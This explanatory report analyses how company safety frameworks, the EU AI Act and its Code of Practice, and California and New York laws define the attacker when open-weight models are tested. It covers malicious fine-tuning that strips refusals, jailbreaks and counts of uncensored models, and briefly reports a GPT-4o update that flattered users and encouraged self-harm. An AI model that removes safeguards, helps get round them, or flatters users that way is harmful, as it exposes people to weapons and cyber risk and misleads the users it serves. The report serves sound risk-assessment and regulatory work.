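# How safety frameworks and regulators specify the attacker for open-weight testing

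## Why a test of open weights has to assume an attacker

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen family. A closed model runs only on computers its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Before releasing a powerful model of either kind, many developers test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, most often with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. Such a test requires assumptions about the attacker. Company policies, European law and government testing guidance describe the attacker in phrases that range from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to "determined actor" and imply quite different levels of skill, money and time. These assumptions matter most for open weights, because a developer that gets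 them wrong cannot correct the mistake after release.

### What release changes

Publishing weights has benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that an organisation can run the model privately, adapt it to its own work, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or retire, and that some safety research needs the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that for countries without the computing power to train their own models, downloading a model is one of the few ways to get AI they control.

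The same openness takes away most of a developer's usual tools. A company serving a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, patch faults or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It could take down its own page, but people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

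In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that the order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and it disabled both models for all customers. It disputed the need for the order because the demonstration it saw had found only minor flaws that other public models could find. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that access returned once the government relaxed its controls. Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic was able to cut off access to its models. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that this isn't possible for a model like Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot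 AI published on July 27.

This matters more because open models are capable. In cyber tests published in July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Malicious fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected data. Most people who do it want something harmless, such as a model that writes better summaries of legal documents. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the harmful kind malicious fine-tuning and gives it two aims.

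Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but the explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* argues that this training changes what a model will say without removing what it has learned. An attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away and regain access to that knowledge.

The other aim is to add capability. The modifier trains the model on material from a dangerous field, or trains it to make better use of tools such as a web browser. Wallace and colleagues note that this can happen without malice. A security firm that makes a model better at finding software flaws may also make it more dangerous.

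Gomes objects that this problem is not unique to open weights. Researchers removed the safeguards from the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. The objection is fair, since closing the weights does not by itself make a model safe. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data its customers send and can shut the service off. With open weights, the retraining happens on someone else's machine, and the developer may never learn of it.

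### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by counting how many unsafe requests the model refuses. Wallace and colleagues see "one key flaw" in this method, which is that it covers only the released version. In their own tests, gpt-oss as released scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer, but it passed the human expert baseline after the OpenAI team retrained it. The original score reflected the model's refusal to answer, which anyone with the weights can change. Other scores moved less. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so testers have to measure the effect of retraining rather than assume it produces an expert.

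Hadley reports a cruder version of the same comparison. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, one question at a time and without attempting a jailbreak. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals. Two of the models were versions that outsiders had stripped of their safety training and posted online, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Two models are a small sample, though the direction of the difference is unsurprising.

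Sometimes refusals hide very little of what a model can do. Days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the version Moonshot AI was hosting. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A test of the hosted version cannot show what further training could add, which is the open question for such a model.

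The tester has to alter the model and decide how hard to try to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. The best defences they know of last for several hundred steps of hostile training when outside teams attack them. If they are right, a developer learns nothing from testing only whether the safeguards can be removed, because the answer is always yes. A useful test can measure the resources an attack takes and what the attacker gains, which both depend on who is attacking.

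A release decision depends largely on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. An organisation with the money and talent to train a comparable model from scratch gains little from the release, so the strongest attacker imaginable is a poor choice for measuring that risk. For their test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues therefore set an upper as well as a lower limit on the attacker's capability. They assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not have built such a model alone. Every test assumes an attacker through its choice of training data, budget and number of attempts per task, even if the published results never mention one.

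### The parts of an attacker specification

An attacker specification states or implies the skill, resources, time and aims that a test assumes the attacker has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a six-attribute taxonomy for writing one. It separates skill in machine learning from knowledge of the harmful field, which the word "expert" tends to merge. Skill in machine learning covers typing prompts into a model, running a private copy, building automated tools around it, and retraining it. Knowledge of the harmful field is what the person knows about a subject such as virology or network intrusion before getting any help from the model.

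Someone can be a good virologist without knowing how to retrain a model, or a good machine-learning engineer without being able to judge a laboratory protocol. Testers use the attacker's assumed skill in machine learning to decide what to do to the weights, and the attacker's assumed knowledge of the field to decide whose uplift to measure. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. A beginner needs the model to supply nearly everything, while a specialist may want help with two or three hard steps.

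An attacker needs money for computing and materials, but retraining the model may take little of it. Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether the main obstacle is finding suitable training data. If it is, knowledge of the field limits the person modifying the model more than the price of computing does, and a specification that gives only a budget omits the main constraint.

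Equipment is separate from money because some laboratories and regulated materials are not for sale to strangers. Zhang also distinguishes equipment the attacker owns from equipment an employer or university provides and can take away. The number of people matters because a group can divide the work, with one member retraining the model and another doing the laboratory work. Time limits how many times the attacker can fail and try again. Zhang asks whether five attempts at a task or a hundred would better match what a given attacker could sustain. The choice matters because a model may fail a task in five attempts but solve it within a hundred.

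### Modifier, end user and weight thief

Even a complete specification can describe the wrong actor. These documents describe at least three, often under the same name. The modifier alters the released weights, the end user causes harm with the altered model, and the weight thief breaks into a developer's systems to steal weights that are not public.

Much of the most careful writing about attackers concerns people who steal model weights. The research organisation RAND has defined five tiers of attacker, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its second tier, as Zhang summarises it, is a single person proficient in information security with a few weeks and up to $10,000. These tiers help decide how well to guard a server, but they measure the ability to break in, which an attacker doesn't need when the weights are free to download.

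Publishing a model's weights also means that attackers no longer have to steal them. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in a passage that Zhang quotes, says that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to be a serious theft threat at the level of RAND's third tier, which covers crime syndicates and insiders. These actors would therefore struggle to steal the weights, but need only an internet connection to download them once they are public.

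The modifier and the end user are harder to keep apart because they can be the same person, but the difficult case is when they are different people. A specialist strips a model's safeguards and posts the result, and a novice downloads it. The novice needs no machine-learning skill, training data or retraining budget. If testers assume a novice throughout, they leave the refusals in place and find little danger. Testers who assume a specialist throughout may credit the end user with knowledge of biology that a novice lacks, and so miss how much the model adds for someone starting from nothing. The specification for this case therefore needs both a specialist modifier and a novice end user. Wallace and colleagues come close to this in a footnote, where they concede that assembling some of their training data takes more expertise than a novice has, and treat their results as an upper bound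 on novice uplift.

There is good evidence that this division of labour is ordinary. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, posted between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. Other accounts had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that can run on consumer hardware. Only 24 percent of the people who made such models also redistributed them. After one account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face, other copies remained elsewhere. Some developers have built the stripped models into Telegram chat bots, which people can use without technical knowledge. Modifying a model now takes less skill too. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

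The counts are rough because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the entries and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. Other work points to the same pattern. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, far more downloads than there are people who know how to make such a model. Download counts don't show how many people use the models, or how many use them for crime, and a few very popular models raise the average. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces 7 percent of all model downloads on the site to models at least two modifications away from the original, so several strangers may have altered a model between the developer's tests and its use.

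The case has two limits. First, many of the models stripped of their refusals are small. In the 10a Labs data, 41 percent of the entries have between three and eight billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and will not run on a home computer. Hadley regards size as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody offers a stripped frontier model as a hosted service. That seems right, though he describes such a service as a prospect and cites no existing example. Second, he notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse.

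Another limit is that 10a Labs searched for models without safety behaviour, so its figures provide a lot of evidence about refusals but almost none about added capability. A tester can fairly assume that a novice will find a capable open-weight model with its refusals removed. It is much less certain that the novice will also find one that a specialist has trained in virology, because someone with the skill would have to do that work and then share the model freely.

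### Which documents bind

Three kinds of document specify the attacker, and they differ in how binding they are. One kind is the frontier safety framework, a developer's own published policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. Zhang counted twelve developers with such a framework in April 2026. The commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, although a California law, SB 53, now requires frontier developers to disclose their risk practices.

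The EU AI Act is binding law. The European Commission can enforce it from August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the expert report of the same name. The Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by signing it or by other means. Testing guidance from government bodies such as the AI Security Institute and CAISI is advisory. The US pre-release review that a presidential order set up in June 2026 is also voluntary, as Hadley notes.

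European law also places few duties on people who modify models. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes argues that removing refusals takes so little computing that it falls below any such threshold. For the most capable models, the legal duty to anticipate what modifiers will do therefore rests with the developer who publishes the weights.

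## "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in legislation

Laws that require developers to anticipate misuse of a model usually limit the duty to misuse that is "foreseeable", a term with a long history in negligence law. After an injury, a court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact chain of events. This test works well enough for deciding liability because the court already knows what happened. A tester working before release doesn't know how the model will be misused, and has to specify details that a court can leave vague, such as how much computing power the attacker buys and how many weeks the attacker keeps trying.

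### The AI Act's definition

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" appears in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions. Point 13 covers any use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Those other systems include other AI systems, so a provider has to think about software agents as well as people. (A provider, in the Act, is roughly the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.)

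The definition in point 13 is close to circular. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it comes from reasonably foreseeable behaviour, and the list does not separately define "reasonably foreseeable behaviour". Point 13 also does not mention skill, money, time or motive.

The definition also depends on point 12, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore determines which uses fall outside the intended purpose. This is easy for a program that sorts job applications. But the developer of an open-weight model usually hopes that people will adapt it to purposes the developer never thought of, so fine-tuning alone can hardly count as misuse. The developer can prohibit using the model to build weapons in the documentation, which makes weapons work a misuse but doesn't specify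 who might attempt it or how well equipped they would be.

### A phrase from machine safety

Much of the AI Act is modelled on EU product safety law, where the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" was already common. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 refers to protecting people from risks that arise from the intended use or "any reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a machine. *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the European Commission's proposal for that regulation, defines the phrase as a use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A typical case is a worker who means no harm but reaches past a guard to clear a jam because switching the machine off takes too long.

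*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, a guide from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2021), ties foreseeable misuse to "lawful and readily predictable human behavior" and describes the user as acting in good faith. If the user knows that the use is unlawful, the guide classes it as abuse, which manufacturers generally need not plan for. On that reading, hardly any of the attackers in a weapons or cyber test would count as foreseeable misusers. The definition would better fit an accident described in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), in which a well-meaning user fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and weakens its safety training without noticing. Standard evaluations often miss the change.

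There are good reasons not to apply the lawful-user reading to AI. The guide isn't binding, and it makes an exception for fields such as security, where the work is meant to guard against abuse. Nothing in the wording of Article 3(13) limits it to lawful conduct. In at least one part of the Act, the phrase now has to cover criminals. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to ban certain systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. To stay outside the ban, a provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material needs safeguards that take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account. A recital extends this to people who get around the safeguards, which would include someone who tricks an image generator into making child abuse material.

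In the guide, CEN and CENELEC recommend judging what is foreseeable from how people have used similar products, from accident records, and from whether the user is ordinary, instructed, skilled or professional. This list would help a tester because it is a crude attacker specification, and Article 3(13) has nothing like it.

### The duties on general-purpose models

A more basic limit is that Article 3(13) applies only to AI systems, and weights released for download are a model. The Act separates a system, such as a finished chatbot, from a general-purpose AI model, the trained component on which companies build such products.

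The phrase matters most in the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Under *Recital 65*, providers of these systems should cover uses they can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour", a phrase from older machinery rules. Under the same recital, they should not have to train the system further to address foreseeable misuse. The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Omnibus moved them to December 2027 for one group of these systems and August 2028 for the other.

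Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, based on "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Gomes notes that the Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The presumption can therefore cover open-weight models, many of which a strict reading of the definition might exclude because they tend to trail the best closed models.

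Article 3(65) refers to foreseeable effects, whereas Article 3(13) refers to foreseeable behaviour. The wording of Article 3(65) suits open weights better because nobody has to settle what the model was for, and a poisoning or a power cut is a negative effect whether or not the person who caused it acted in good faith. But it also drops the one reference to a person. A developer can foresee that a model might help cause an epidemic without any view on whether the culprit is a student or a laboratory director.

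*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. The article doesn't specify the adversary's skill, budget or deadline, and it doesn't mention fine-tuning. Adversarial testing in the ordinary sense of the term could therefore mean that a developer's staff spend a week typing jailbreaks into the hosted version or a month retraining the weights.

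A regulator could argue against the first developer that once leading companies fine-tune their own models to look for danger, a test that leaves the weights unchanged falls behind the state of the art. The argument is sound, but it can show only that a tester should retrain the model, not how much data or computing power to use, because "state of the art" describes the quality of the tester's methods, not the attacker's means.

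The recitals go further than the article. *Recital 110* mentions intentional misuse and lists factors that influence systemic risk, including release strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it refers to "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". Lower barriers matter most to people who could not overcome the old ones, so this wording faintly suggests that the end user should be someone with little expertise. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own.

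According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, a reproduction of the official text, providers should carry out the evaluations particularly before they first place the model on the market. For open weights, that is also the last point at which a bad result can stop the release. Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but this duty concerns weight theft, so publishing the weights makes most of it pointless.

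Developers who get this wrong can be fined. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), the exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, and the Commission's AI Office can fine providers up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until a harmonised European standard exists, the Code of Practice provides much of the detail that the Act lacks. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that signatories must allow a safety margin in case their tests fail to bring out a model's full ability.

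### Foreseeing an attack and choosing its strength

It is foreseeable on any reading that someone will take a newly released model and remove its refusals in an afternoon. 10a Labs counted thousands of such models, and Gomes cites research in which ten well-chosen training examples were enough to break a model's safety training. In this case, foreseeability nearly determines how to test. The attack takes so little effort that a developer can run every well-known method and keep the version that refuses least, and the realistic attacker and the strongest attacker end up with much the same model. Foreseeability still doesn't specify the end user or the number of attempts.

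A criminal group that fine-tunes the model on specialist data is a harder case. There is plenty of evidence that people remove refusals but little that they add dangerous skills, so a developer could argue that such a group is speculative. A regulator could answer that criminals hire specialists in other trades and that much of the scientific literature is free to read. The regulator seems likely to win that argument for a model with strong biology skills, and the developer would then have to simulate "a criminal group". That could be three people with published papers and $5,000, or an organisation with a doctoral-level biologist on its payroll, unpublished laboratory records and $500,000. Both are foreseeable. If the model crosses a capability threshold only after the second group's training, the developer can determine the test result by choosing which group to simulate, and either choice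 complies with the wording of the law.

The strongest attacker that anyone can foresee is a state, for example one whose laboratory spends months on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Governments do take an interest in open weights. Özcan and colleagues recall that Chinese military users allegedly adapted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. If tests had to match the strongest foreseeable attacker, every developer of an open-weight model would have to imitate a state programme before release, and few could afford to.

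Most people would say that this goes too far because such a state could train a comparable model itself. That is an argument about marginal risk rather than foreseeability, and the AI Act leaves some room for it. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But neither provision explicitly compares the risk with and without the release, so a developer that leaves states out of its tests has to make the argument itself.

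The "reasonably foreseeable misuse" standard rules out testing a model with every safeguard in place and calling the result a finding about an open-weight model. But it stops being informative at about the point where testers start to disagree.

### A limit on technical effort

The EU Act's ban on sexual images and child abuse material puts a limit on the modifier's effort. A system not meant to produce such material is banned only if it lacks reasonable safeguards and the output is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification". The matching recital describes the circumvention that providers must plan for in similar terms. Under the recital, what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

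The amendment's test is more useful than foreseeability alone because it separates attackers by what they have to do. It covers someone who rewords a prompt, but not a laboratory that retrains the model for a month. It is less clear whether it covers someone who spends an afternoon removing the model's refusals, which takes little computing power or skill but changes the weights. The amendment does not define "significant", so a lawyer could argue either way.

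The limit also applies only to that ban. The Omnibus left Articles 3(13), 3(65) and 55 unchanged. If anything, this helps those who want tough testing of general-purpose models. The legislators excluded significant technical modification from one prohibition but added no such exclusion to the testing duty, so a developer would have trouble arguing that Article 55 implicitly contains the same limit.

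### California and New York

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) uses the same word, defining a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the harm at risk must be more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or very large financial damage, and the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model must "materially contribute" to it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the damage figure at over $1 billion in a single incident.

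The California definition requires that the risk be foreseeable and material, and that the model contribute materially to the harm. Goodwin also lists an exclusion for risks from publicly accessible information. Together, these provisions bring the law closer to a marginal-risk standard than anything in the AI Act's definitions. A developer could argue, with some support in the text, that a state able to train its own model gains nothing material from the release. The developer could make a similar argument about a novice who gets from the model only what a library would have provided.

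SB 53, like the European text, leaves the attacker unspecified. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises one of the law's scenarios as a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the assistance but doesn't specify who receives it. The recipient could be a novice or a specialist, so a tester who wants to know what an attacker could achieve with that help has to choose which to test. Since the law mainly requires disclosure, each developer can choose its own attacker and then describe its approach publicly.

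In October 2025, when New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum described its standard as narrower than California's because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. It is probable that somebody will strip the refusals from a popular model, but on present evidence it is perhaps only foreseeable that a particular kind of criminal group will train it in virology and then succeed. A probability test would therefore exclude many of the rare and very severe cases for which developers run these evaluations.

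The bill's wording is a poor guide to the duty that New York developers will face, because Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025. That month President Trump also signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so displacing either law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

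### Laws that draw a numerical line on modification

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training. The threshold determines which models the law covers but doesn't specify how much an attacker might spend on them.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a fine-tuning threshold that looks more like a specification of the attacker. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* traces SB 53 to a working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. With less fine-tuning, the result would have remained a derivative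 of the original, and the original developer's duty of care would have covered it.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original, though this threshold is only indicative. Latham & Watkins add that a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

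The two cutoffs nearly coincide for a model at SB 1047's entry point of 10²⁶ operations, since one third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. For a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵, one third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a ninth of the Californian number.

The drafters needed to decide who should do the paperwork and bear the liability when a second company substantially changes the first company's model, and a rough measure of effort is sensible for that purpose. The original developer answers for everything below the line, but there is no sign that the drafters meant the line as the attacker's budget, with developers required to test every modification up to that size. That would have a developer spend up to a third of its training computation on attacking its own model before each release. Acquiring legal duties also doesn't make a modifier above the line any less dangerous.

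The three attackers show that the line would be a poor specification. Removing refusals falls below it, as Gomes pointed out, and the criminal group's fine-tuning almost certainly does too. Only the state might cross it, but a state running a covert weapons programme will not send model documentation to the AI Office.

Computing power is also a poor measure of danger, since a modifier's main obstacle may be getting suitable training data. A group with good virology data and a few thousand dollars would stay far below both thresholds, while a company could exceed them by training the model to improve its Finnish.

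## "Relevant misuse actors" in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't describe the adversary. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes further by requiring a signatory's tests to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk. Elicitation is work to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025.

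A developer that signs the Code therefore has to test with some attacker in mind. It also decides early on, when it writes its risk scenarios, which attackers are relevant.

### The developer writes the scenario

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios describing how the harm might occur. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate, but the measure contains no further instructions. A developer could describe the attacker's training, budget and equipment over several pages, or mention "malicious actors" in one sentence and devote the rest of the scenario to the pathogen.

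Appendix 3.2 requires the tests to match the attacker in this scenario. As with foreseeable misuse, a developer worried about a criminal group could define it as three people with $5,000 or as a group with $500,000 and a doctoral biologist. The developer could report that it followed the appendix in either case, though a test based on the second group is much harder to pass.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer that chose a weak attacker to get a low score would not meet the definition. It would be harder to show that a developer fell short if it chose a moderately capable attacker and gave reasons.

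The Code's risk descriptions limit the choice of attacker more than Measure 2.2 does. The entries for weapons and for cyberattacks both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack. The first points to novices and the second mostly to people who could already attempt an attack. Under the glossary, a list that follows "including" is a minimum, so a developer that wrote only a novice scenario, or only an expert one, would leave out part of the risk. This is probably the best argument in the Code for testing against more than one attacker, although it concerns the end user and doesn't settle how skilled the person modifying the model is.

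Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk that developers draw on when they identify risks. These include the release strategy, how easily an attacker can remove the model's guardrails, and "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". The last item partly specifies an attacker, but it sets no values for any of the three factors, and they can conflict. There may be many people with little capacity and few with a lot, and a developer could argue that the capable groups are too rare to matter. Another appendix weakens that argument because it lists the ability of a small number of actors to cause disproportionate harm as a typical feature of systemic risks.

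Developers must also gather outside information, through methods such as incident databases, market analyses and expert interviews, and use it to design their tests. The counts of Hugging Face models stripped of their refusals are information of this kind. Given those counts, an open-weight developer would struggle to defend a scenario in which the refusals stay in place.

### Matching the attacker's skill

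Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work to "enhance" a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range that someone could likely attain. Their examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing per task and added tools. The definition seems to cover both aims of malicious fine-tuning, since training a model on virology data and removing its refusals both enhance its capabilities.

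The tests must at least use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of missing what the model can do, and match the relevant misuse actors. The glossary places the state of the art beyond "best practice", which it defines as what developers of such models accept among themselves, so a developer can't defend a weak method by saying its competitors use it too.

This limits the developer's freedom. The developer has to use the best available techniques even if the scenario features an amateur, so choosing a weak attacker should not produce a weak test. On this reading, the choice of attacker can only make the test harder.

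But here, as in Article 55, the state of the art determines only which technique to use, not how much compute or data. The duty to "minimise" under-elicitation calls for more of both but sets no limit, because more training might always reveal slightly more capability. Signatories also accept that their efforts should be proportionate to the risk. The obvious limit is the relevant actor's budget, which depends on the scenario the developer wrote.

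The Code is also hard to apply when the person who modifies a model is not the person who uses it. A hobbyist may retrain a model to remove its safeguards and never misuse it, while the novice who downloads it has almost no elicitation skill beyond typing prompts. Read literally, the Code would require a developer with a novice scenario to match only the novice's skill, because the hobbyist would not be a "misuse actor".

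The drafters can't have intended developers to test a model only with every refusal intact. The glossary's general definition of "model" covers versions with few or no safeguards, so such a test would be incomplete whoever the end user is. A sensible developer would also count whatever a novice can download as part of the novice's capabilities. But the Code doesn't settle whether the developer must assume that somebody will post a version with specialist training in virology.

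Appendix 3.2 also requires tests to match the expected context of use, including tools and supporting software that people already use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use". This particularly affects developers that publish their weights. Unlike a company that hosts its own model, they can exclude hardly any uses, so they should test with the best publicly known software for, say, automated hacking.

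### The testers' own resources

Appendix 3.4 requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the dangerous field. Suggested evidence of either includes a doctorate, three years of relevant work or having developed a widely used evaluation method. Teams also need adequate computing power and staff, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineering support to catch refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods.

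These provisions should prevent incompetent testing, but they describe the tester rather than the attacker, so a team of specialists can still choose to simulate a weak attacker, such as three amateurs with $5,000. The 20 days also have to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, which may leave only a week or two for the attack itself. Someone who has downloaded the weights can spend a year on an attack and wait for better methods to appear.

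One period can't easily be converted into the other, because a professional team may do in a week what takes amateurs months. Four weeks seems ample for removing refusals and enough for a modest attempt at adding skills, but it is less convincing as a simulation of a well-funded group working for half a year.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially or managerially, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. Signatories are also exempt if they searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

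Outside evaluators follow the same appendix, so by default they would match the actors in the developer's scenario. Their independence still helps because they have no stake in a low score, and the developer must include any available reports from them in its own report to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality. An evaluator who thought the assumed attacker was too weak could say so in a report that the regulator would read.

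### Safeguards and the safety margin

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, and requires developers to take the release strategy into account. Some of the safeguards it lists work only on a hosted model, but a developer of open weights can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or hold the weights back at first.

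If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, a safeguard can be "sufficiently" robust only against a particular attacker, and the Code doesn't specify which one.

Developers can partly avoid this problem. Under Appendix 3.3, the more their decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. A developer can therefore assume that its safeguards will fail and try to show that the model is acceptable without them. Its report to the AI Office must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited". For open weights, the decision should depend on the fully elicited risks, but the developer still needs to know which attacker's effort counts as full elicitation.

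Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable levels of dangerous capability, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must account for three possibilities: tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, its capabilities may improve later, and people may get around its safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

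Suppose a developer sets its limit at 60 percent on a virology test, and its model scores 48 percent after $5,000 of fine-tuning. The model passes with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 15. If a $500,000 attack would raise the score to 58 percent, the model would fail that test with either margin. In principle, then, a wide margin can make up for a weak attacker. But the developer chooses both, and if it never ran the larger attack, it has little basis for deciding how wide the margin should be.

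### What the regulator sees, and when

A signatory explains its decision to the Commission's AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report covers how the developer identified and modelled the risks, how it assumes people will use the model, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what resources its testers had. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Code doesn't require a separate description of the attacker, but an official could usually reconstruct one from the report's details of the training data, the computing budget and the number of attempts.

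Measure 7.2 may be more revealing because it requires the developer to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, an honest developer would include attacks stronger than the one it tested, such as retraining by a group with better data. An official could then ask how likely those attacks are.

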